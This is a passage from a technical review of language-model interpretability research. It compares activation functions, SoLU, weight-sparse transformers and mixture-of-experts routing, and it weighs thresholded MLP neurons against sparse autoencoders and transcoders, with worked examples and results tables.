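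Plain ReLU was behind throughout training. ReGLU finished within 0.2% of SwiGLU, and squared ReLU lagged in the middle of training but ended up comparable. Both also produce exact zeros, so exact zeros alone don't explain why plain ReLU did worse.

Squared ReLU was also the sparsest by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which counts a neuron as off if its output is small. With 95% of its neurons off, the missing outputs added up to a fifth of the block's output, and the error was nearly twice as large for ReLU and ReGLU. This is partly because squaring increases the ratio between large and small values. Squaring 0.1 and 2, for example, gives 0.01 and 4, so the larger value is 400 times the smaller instead of 20 times. Given the same pre-activations, ReLU and squared ReLU are zero on exactly the same tokens, so squaring makes small positive values easier to ignore without creating new zeros.

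Plain ReLU's poorer results may be due to its zero slope for negative inputs. A neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every token gets no gradient and can't recover. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem while still ending up with exact zeros. In their models, which have gated neurons, a negative gate pre-activation goes through SiLU with probability $p$ during training and otherwise becomes zero. With $p=0.3$, a pre-activation of −1 has a 30% chance of becoming −0.269 and otherwise becomes 0. The neuron still gets a gradient some of the time, and the model adapts to zeros. For the last 5% of training, and whenever the model is in use, every gate is an ordinary ReLU.

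| Training | Gate in use | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 3B model | Exact zeros, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 | 0.0002% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 | 94.8% |
| Random mixture only | ReLU | 2.305 | 2.257 | not reported |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 88.5% |

The full method recovers about 60% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and about three quarters in the larger one. On standard benchmarks, the 3B model averaged 0.509, compared with 0.515 for SiLU and 0.486 for ReLU. The third row shows that the final ReLU phase is essential. Training with SiLU and switching to ReLU at the end produced 79.9% zeros, but Lomeli and colleagues did not consider that model competitive.

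The model trained with ReLU throughout has the most zeros, but this doesn't make it easier to interpret, because a large fraction of its neurons are dead, with gate weights close to zero. When training began with SiLU, there were no dead neurons. The 88.5% in the last row should therefore include more zeros from neurons that are active on some other token, and those zeros are the informative ones. Lomeli and colleagues were mainly interested in speed and did not test whether the neurons were readable.

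Many open models still use SwiGLU despite these results. The model in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* is a compromise that has both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons. Mixture-of-experts models produce exact zeros in another way, by running only some groups of neurons on each token.

### Softmax linear units

Most of these activation functions were designed for prediction or speed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed one to make neurons easier to interpret. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its share of a softmax over the whole block:

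$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i=z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A large value suppresses the smaller ones. Pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which is close to sparse but contains no exact zeros. A pattern spread evenly over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This favors representing a feature with one neuron instead of many.

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this loss in performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the average of the values and rescales them to a standard size. With it, the models matched ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

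They then compared 300 neurons from SoLU models with 300 from ordinary models. An evaluator spent one or two minutes looking at the texts that activated each neuron most, without knowing which kind of model it came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. The difference was smaller in the 64-layer models, at 42% compared with 33%.

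The LayerNorm that repaired the models also weakens this result. A calculation with four neurons shows how (leaving out the LayerNorm's learned weights):

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The largest value in the first row is nearly nine times the largest in the second after SoLU, but less than twice as large after LayerNorm. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible in the SoLU values and still have a large effect on the rest of the model. LayerNorm also shifts the three neurons that were at zero in the first row away from zero.

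Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models use this route. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as one would expect if the LayerNorm restores hidden features. This evidence is informal because the person sorting the examples knew which were which. The recovery in performance also fits this explanation.

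They later became more pessimistic about their interpretability test too, because it covers only strong activations, which may be misleading in a model designed to make strong activations clean. However, the evaluator in the original test who was least willing to ignore weak activations found a larger difference in SoLU's favour than the other two did, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable.

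### Why a sparse neuron can still have two meanings

Bricken and colleagues had hoped that sparse activations would prevent polysemanticity in an architecture where every neuron was strictly on or off and small values could not encode features. They changed their minds because of a counterexample.

Suppose a model has one binary neuron. The text always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, and that feature determines the correct output. The model makes the best possible prediction based only on whether the neuron is on. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. This is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gives to the correct output, averaged over all cases.

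- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain when it is on, and the loss is 0. When it is off, three features are equally likely, and the loss is $\ln 3$. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for A and B, two features remain possible in either state. The loss is always $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The features never occur together, so they can't interfere with each other, and there is no second neuron to spread them over. The neuron is polysemantic only because that makes it more informative.

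A stricter limit on activity doesn't remove the incentive. In this setting, a neuron that is on for a share $s$ of cases lowers the loss by

$$H(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

which is largest at one half. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely features and each neuron may be on at most 1% of the time. A neuron that responds to one feature lowers the loss by 0.008, and one that responds to ten lowers it by 0.056. Only a limit as low as the frequency of a single feature would keep them apart.

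The result does depend on its assumptions:

- **Equal frequencies.** If A occurs half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, a neuron for A alone does best.
- **Too few neurons.** Three neurons with one meaning each can identify all four features, since D is present when all three are off. Two neurons can do the same if one responds to A and B and the other to A and C, so sharing helps when neurons are scarce.
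- **Only two values.** A neuron that outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3 can identify every feature, and the loss can get as close to 0 as one likes. But then its size carries the meaning, and knowing that it is on isn't enough.
- **Cross-entropy.** With squared error on the four output probabilities, both neurons score 0.5, so the preference disappears. Most sparse autoencoders train on squared error.

Real features also overlap and are often only weakly related to the next token. The calculation shows that being rarely active and responding to only one thing are separate properties, but it doesn't show how many neurons in a trained model are polysemantic.

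### Sparse weights as well as sparse activations

In the counterexample, a neuron can respond to a second feature without penalty. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged this by limiting the model's connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

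They also made activations sparse by keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values at each point in the model and setting the rest to zero. Some sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability. They replaced LayerNorm with a variant that rescales values without subtracting their average, so that zeros stay zero.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

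In the quotation-mark circuit, the first MLP block produces two important values. One is positive after either kind of opening mark. The other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so the model can use its sign to choose the right mark. The negative value is available because the model keeps values by absolute size, whereas ReLU would have set it to zero.

Even with sparse weights, only some units in the circuits have a single meaning across all the training text. Others have several, especially in harder tasks. A weight-sparse model also requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, so these models are small, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

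### Replacing every value with one of two levels

Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether on and off are enough. They gave each unit in a circuit a lower and an upper level, then replaced each value below the midpoint with the lower level and every other value with the upper one.

To find starting levels for a unit, they tried cutoffs at a quarter, half and three quarters of its observed range, and averaged the values on each side. They then gradually changed the unit from its normal behaviour to the two-level rule, adjusting it along the way. The lower level doesn't have to be zero, so the test also works for a unit with a different resting value.

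Suppose a unit's values cluster around 0 and 2.1. The test replaces each value with the center of its cluster, so 1.9 and 2.4 both become 2.1. If the circuit still does its task, it didn't need the exact values. This test is stricter than showing that a unit is active only when some concept is present, because such a unit can still carry further information in the size of its activation.

Many circuits still worked after the replacement, though the results were noisy. Models tended to do better if they had more total parameters with the same number of non-zero weights, or more non-zero weights with the same total. Gao and colleagues call the number of non-zero weights L0, a term that elsewhere usually refers to active units. The second trend is surprising because more non-zero weights made the circuits larger. The model with the smallest circuits may therefore not be the one whose units are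 easiest to describe as on or off.

Some units need more than two levels even though their meaning is clear. In a task about closing nested lists, one unit takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Using only two levels would merge two of these cases. The values of other units grow steadily through the text so that attention can favour recent tokens.

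In the list task, a cutoff also fails inside the model. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later attention head acts as a cutoff on that average. But the average depends on length, so two brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens and only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would push the value below the cutoff, and the full model did start to close such lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. No fixed cutoff can work because a small value can mean either a shallow list or a deep list in a long text.

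### A neuron that responds in both directions

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied the individual weights that feed such neurons. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%. On fresh text, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In a second weight-sparse model, which Drori trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract roles had little chance of passing.

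One neuron in the story model seems to respond in two directions. Its pre-activation averages −2.0, but rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and falls to between −6.4 and −7.2, mostly on "is" and "are". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 of its 86 non-zero input weights with the strongest effects. Six raise the pre-activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation, and three to narrower patterns. Not all of these weights passed the test individually.

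They suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of the negative response, because "is" and "are" often come shortly after a comma or full stop. This is the weakest part of their account, because the weights' measured effects are on the punctuation itself, while the most negative values occur on the verbs.

The activation function also makes the two directions much less equal. GELU leaves a pre-activation of 3.5 almost unchanged, but turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically 0. Going from an average token to "is" changes the neuron's activation by about 0.05, while going to "whispered" changes it by more than 3.5. The input weights clearly distinguish "is" from an average token, but this neuron passes very little of that difference on to the rest of the model.

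## Comparing thresholded neurons with learned dictionaries

A researcher who wants units with a clear "on" state can put a cutoff on a model's own neurons or train a dictionary of latents. The dictionary can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Neurons need no training, while Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three hours on one high-end GPU to train a transcoder for a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. The latents also depend on the training setup, so a dictionary is worth training only if it does something that neurons can't.

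### Scoring neurons as if they were latents

An MLP block already has the form of a dictionary, with neurons in place of latents. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore ran neurons through SAEBench, the standard tests for autoencoders. They tested the neurons with all activations kept at their full values, and again with only the ten largest activations kept on each token. As a baseline, they used the neurons of a model with random weights. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

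| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated explanations | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of output variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

Sparse probing tests probes that use only a few units. The third test removes the 20 units most closely tied to a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and measures how much accuracy recovers. Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage, since most differences are small compared with the variation between test settings. Dictionaries do better than neurons on explanations and on separating concepts, though Ye and colleagues found the separation test unstable.

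Neurons in the random model, which have learned nothing, reach a probing score of 0.798, presumably because different words still produce different activations. The trained model's neurons score 0.827, which is 0.029 above that baseline, and the SAE scores 0.846, which is 0.048 above it. Compared with these gains, the SAE's lead of 0.019 over the neurons is not negligible. In Llama 3.1 8B the lead is only 0.003, with scores of 0.879 for the SAE, 0.876 for neurons and 0.837 for the random model.

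The baseline uses all the neurons of the random model, so it is a good control for the trained model's full set of neurons, but not for the top-10 neurons or the SAE. The top-10 neurons score below the baseline, but this doesn't show that they are worse than random neurons. The cutoff sets more than 99% of the values to zero, and a random model with the same cutoff would lose information too. The control for the SAE should be an SAE trained on the random model. Heap and colleagues found that such SAEs can get explanation scores close to those of SAEs trained on trained models, so part of the SAE's margin may not come from anything the model learned.

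The cutoff lowers the probing score but raises the explanation score from 0.710 to 0.772, almost to the SAE's level. Without a cutoff, even a tiny positive activation counts as active, and a short description can hardly predict which passages will produce one. The explanation scores mean little in absolute terms, because a judge who called every passage inactive would score higher than any of the methods. The test Ye and colleagues describe uses 14 passages per unit, two of which activate it, so this judge would be right 86% of the time.

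### What positive-only counting leaves out

Ye and colleagues count a unit as active only if its value is above zero. This suits SAE latents, which are never negative, but a gated neuron can respond just as strongly with a negative activation. Their top-10 rule selects neurons by absolute value, so a neuron at −5 can take one of the ten places and then count as inactive. If large activations are equally often positive and negative, as Shabalin and Piotrowski report for Gemma 3 4B, only about five of the ten neurons selected per token count as active. A probe can still use the negative values, but the explanations are based only on positive ones. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units would avoid this.

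Signs also affect their comparison of directions. In the same layer, 66% of transcoder latents had an output direction with a cosine below 0.3 to every neuron's output vector, and only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or may have learned features that the MLP block doesn't have. But they searched for the highest positive cosine. This search would miss a latent that copies a neuron's negative activations, because it writes in the direction opposite to that neuron's output vector. The 66% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of latents that don't match any neuron.

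One of the researchers also examined 50 units of each kind, reading the ten passages that most strongly activated each unit without knowing which kind it was. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 top-10 neurons, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. The transcoder's lead came mostly from shallow patterns, such as a single word or punctuation mark. For every method, between 8 and 11 units matched higher-level concepts. This is weak evidence because it comes from one annotator and only the strongest passages, but it gives no sign that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons.

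### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents, fixing all units outside the circuit at their averages. The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the average difference between the model's scores (logits) for the right and wrong verb forms. Then

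$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{m(\text{all but the circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0 for nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness is 0.05.

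About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, and SAE circuits needed about as many latents. Earlier work had found that neurons performed much worse than SAE latents, but Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes.

The first change was to treat the MLP activations as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP block's output vector, after the output weights had already mixed the activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Nothing similar encourages features to align with individual entries of the output vector.

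The second change was a better estimate of each neuron's effect. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i=(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is its activation on the original sentence and $a_i'$ its activation on a version with the other grammatical number ("The secretary near the cars"). The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes certain quantities at their values on the current sentence, such as attention weights and the gate factor in SiLU, and then needs only one slope. It also halves the slope through the product in a gated neuron, because both factors would otherwise get full credit for the same output.

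This way of choosing neurons doesn't require deciding when each one is active. A neuron at 10 on both sentences gets a score of 0, despite its large activation. A neuron that moves from 0.1 to −0.15 gets a score of 1 if the slope is −4, even though most cutoffs would count it as inactive on both sentences. The resulting list shows which neurons matter for one contrast, but not what any of them means in other text or how large its activation must be to count as active there.

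When there is no second sentence to compare with, the score uses zero in place of $a_i'$, so it also counts the neuron's resting value. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits this way for several other tasks, 12 neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons were always active. Measuring each activation relative to the neuron's usual value might have made this unnecessary.

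One of those tasks was to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. So individual neurons can have understandable roles that affect the output, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

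### Keeping about fifty units per layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign into two units, and count a unit as on for a given token if its activation is among the $k$ largest in its layer, with $k$ around 50 (32, 64 or 128 in their experiments). They prefer this rule to a fixed threshold because activations grow with depth in some models. In Qwen 3, the smallest activation the rule keeps is about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones.

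They then replaced the model's MLP blocks with these few units and compared the result with transcoders on two measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how badly a replacement rebuilds the block's output:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_x\lVert y(x)-\hat y(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert y(x)-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the true output, $\hat y$ the replacement's and $\bar y$ the average output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always using the average. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions move:

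$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the original model and in the model with replacements. If the original gives "is" 0.7 and "are" 0.3, and the altered model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02.

Without correction, the neurons did badly on both FVU and KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B, with an FVU above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map per layer to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still a much higher FVU. The same pattern held in other models. Extra terms in the correction lowered the FVU further but not the KL divergence, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

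This comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence while the transcoders got no matching correction. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer hold most of what a simple correction needs. It doesn't settle which kind of unit is better for prediction, since a transcoder with the same short training might also improve.

Keeping only 50 neurons doesn't show that the others are idle. Without any correction, Szatkowski and colleagues had to keep about 4,200 neurons per block in Gemma 3 4B to stay within 1% of its accuracy. Keeping 50 is a rule for choosing which neurons to read, so a neuron ranked 200th counts as "off" even if it contributes to the output.

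### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions each have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same half of a neuron. Neuron features make up 22% of the active latents in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half, where they are only 7% of the dictionary. Most of the 13 public transcoders in the study show a similar rise with depth, but in the one for Qwen 3 1.7B, the share falls from 26% to 14%.

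These latents are on less often than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical latent is on about a third as often as its neuron is among the top 32. The transcoder may have learned a higher cutoff for the same neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a cutoff on the neuron predicts whether the latent is on by calculating the AUC, which is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the latent is on than on one where it is off. The median AUC was 0.977 for pairs with similar output directions, but 29% of the pairs were below 0.7, and most of those had input directions that didn't match. A cutoff on the neuron can therefore almost replace the latent when both directions match closely.

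The agreement is weaker for faint activations. When a latent that matches a neuron is the strongest latent on a token, the neuron typically ranks about 12th among all neurons. When the latent is only the 32nd strongest, the neuron ranks around 250th, so a top-64 rule would count it as inactive.

The remaining latents look less trustworthy on several tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. When each transcoder had 262,144 latents, only about 20,000 reappeared in the second run, and more than 60% of those were neuron features. They also compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the real block respond to tiny changes in the input. The neuron features alone matched the real block as well as the whole transcoder did, while the other latents showed almost no agreement with it.

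An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Removing the 87 latents that write to the same part of the output lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Of these latents, 63 were closely aligned with the neurons and clearly affected accuracy, while the other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed on their own.

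But the result on random starts depends heavily on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU instead of TopK, about 67,000 latents reappeared, compared with only about 13,000 neuron features. Most of the stable latents therefore weren't copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. This is a good reason not to dismiss every latent that lacks a matching neuron.

### Word pairs

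Neurons do worst on very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages containing the pair and 1,600 containing only one of the two words. They looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best separated the two groups.

In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons averaged an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best single latents averaged between 0.96 and 0.99. A high AUC doesn't prove that the unit represents the pair, so the study also checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair.

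| Model | Units | Pair appears in the strongest example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | JumpReLU transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder with nested training | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

Neurons still carry the information, since eight neurons together reached an AUC of at least 0.98 in every layer tested, nearly as high as eight latents. But if a neuron responds moderately to "social security" and more strongly to something else, raising the cutoff removes the responses to "social security" first. A dictionary can fix this by combining several neurons into one latent.

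The two Qwen transcoders differ greatly even though they have similar AUCs. The better one's training also required smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own. A dictionary doesn't automatically provide specific latents, and the 75.6% figure comes from one well-performing transcoder.

### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router selects 8 of 128 groups of neurons, called experts, for each token and gives each selected expert a weight. Another expert processes every token. The routed experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, so many more neurons are available for specific features. This difference could explain much of the better result on word pairs, even if routing made no difference.

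Routing also produces exact zeros in mixture-of-experts models. When the router selects 8 of 128 experts for a token, about 94% of the routed neurons contribute nothing. But a neuron in an unselected expert is zero because the router chose other experts, regardless of how strongly it would have activated on the token. Its zero is therefore poor evidence that the feature it usually responds to is absent.

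The cutoff for a selected neuron should take the routing weight into account. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measure a neuron's contribution by

$$\rho\,\lvert a\rvert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

where $\rho$ is its expert's routing weight. With output vectors of equal length, a neuron with an activation of 3 in an expert with weight 0.1 contributes less than one with an activation of 1 in an expert with weight 0.5.

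Zhou and colleagues combined these contributions over all the tokens in a sample and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. In six models, two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of their selected neurons. Samples from different domains shared 15–24%, while random selection would give about 6%. A domain's neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains, so knowing which experts are on isn't enough to identify the domain. Because the measure is a total over many tokens, it doesn't determine whether a neuron is on for any one of them.

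In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that routing makes individual neurons less polysemantic. They probed 12 models for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and LaTeX code. In mixture-of-experts models, probes on a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes on many neurons, while in ordinary models single-neuron probes did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better than the ordinary OLMo 7B, so the number of parameters in use is unlikely to explain the difference.

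The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe for an expert uses only tokens that the router sent there. If only 40% of LaTeX tokens reach an expert, a neuron in it could get a perfect score for identifying LaTeX even though it never runs on the other 60%. Herbst and colleagues also choose the best expert from every layer, which gives them many more chances to find a good neuron in these models. Their result supports the claim that neurons are more specific within an expert, but not that one neuron covers a concept throughout the text.

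Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders work poorly on layers with very many neurons. They trained one with 262,144 latents on a 131,584-neuron layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. That is almost enough latents to represent each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but only about a quarter of the neurons had a matching latent. They advise against using transcoders for such models at present. In their circuits for Gemma 4, though, the expert that processes every token often had more influence than all the routed experts combined. In two Qwen models whose circuits they inspected by hand, the neurons of the corresponding expert were largely polysemantic.

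### The case for each

Neurons are part of the model, so researchers who study the same model start with the same units, and there is no reconstruction error. Neurons are also good at broad classification. On 113 probing tasks in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron beat the best transcoder latent on 70 tasks and lost on 18, though those probes apparently used full activations, without the top-k cutoff. The strongest argument against thresholded neurons is that thresholding changes the model too, and a few dozen neurons need a trained correction before they predict well. In Ye and colleagues' tests, keeping only ten neurons lowered the probing score. In the sorting test, neurons also did worse than latents when the examples came from below the top of the range.

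Dictionaries can represent features that no single neuron isolates. For example, the output direction of one latent for "red" in Gemma 3 4B has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons and 0.73 with the nearest single neuron. The strongest objection is that a combination can be interpretable even if the model doesn't use it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents the word pairs and colours that their transcoders found. A researcher can test this by ablating the combination and checking whether the related predictions change, and by retraining the dictionary from another random start.

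The choice therefore depends on the task, the layer and the kind of feature.

| Aim | Better starting point |
|---|---|
| Find what drives a particular prediction | Neurons, selected by their effect on the output |
| Study common features in late layers | Neurons, split by sign, with $k$ around 50 |
| Find specific phrases, especially in early layers | A wide transcoder |
| Describe a unit over most of its active range | Latents, checked with examples from the whole range |
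| Rebuild a block's output from few units | A dictionary |
| Study a mixture-of-experts model | Neurons, scaled by routing weight |

For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four times as many latents as neurons, and suggest starting each latent's input weights at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this initialization raised the share of latents whose input direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead latents. But the initialization makes the dictionary more like the neurons, so a match between them is no longer independent evidence that the neurons are the right units.
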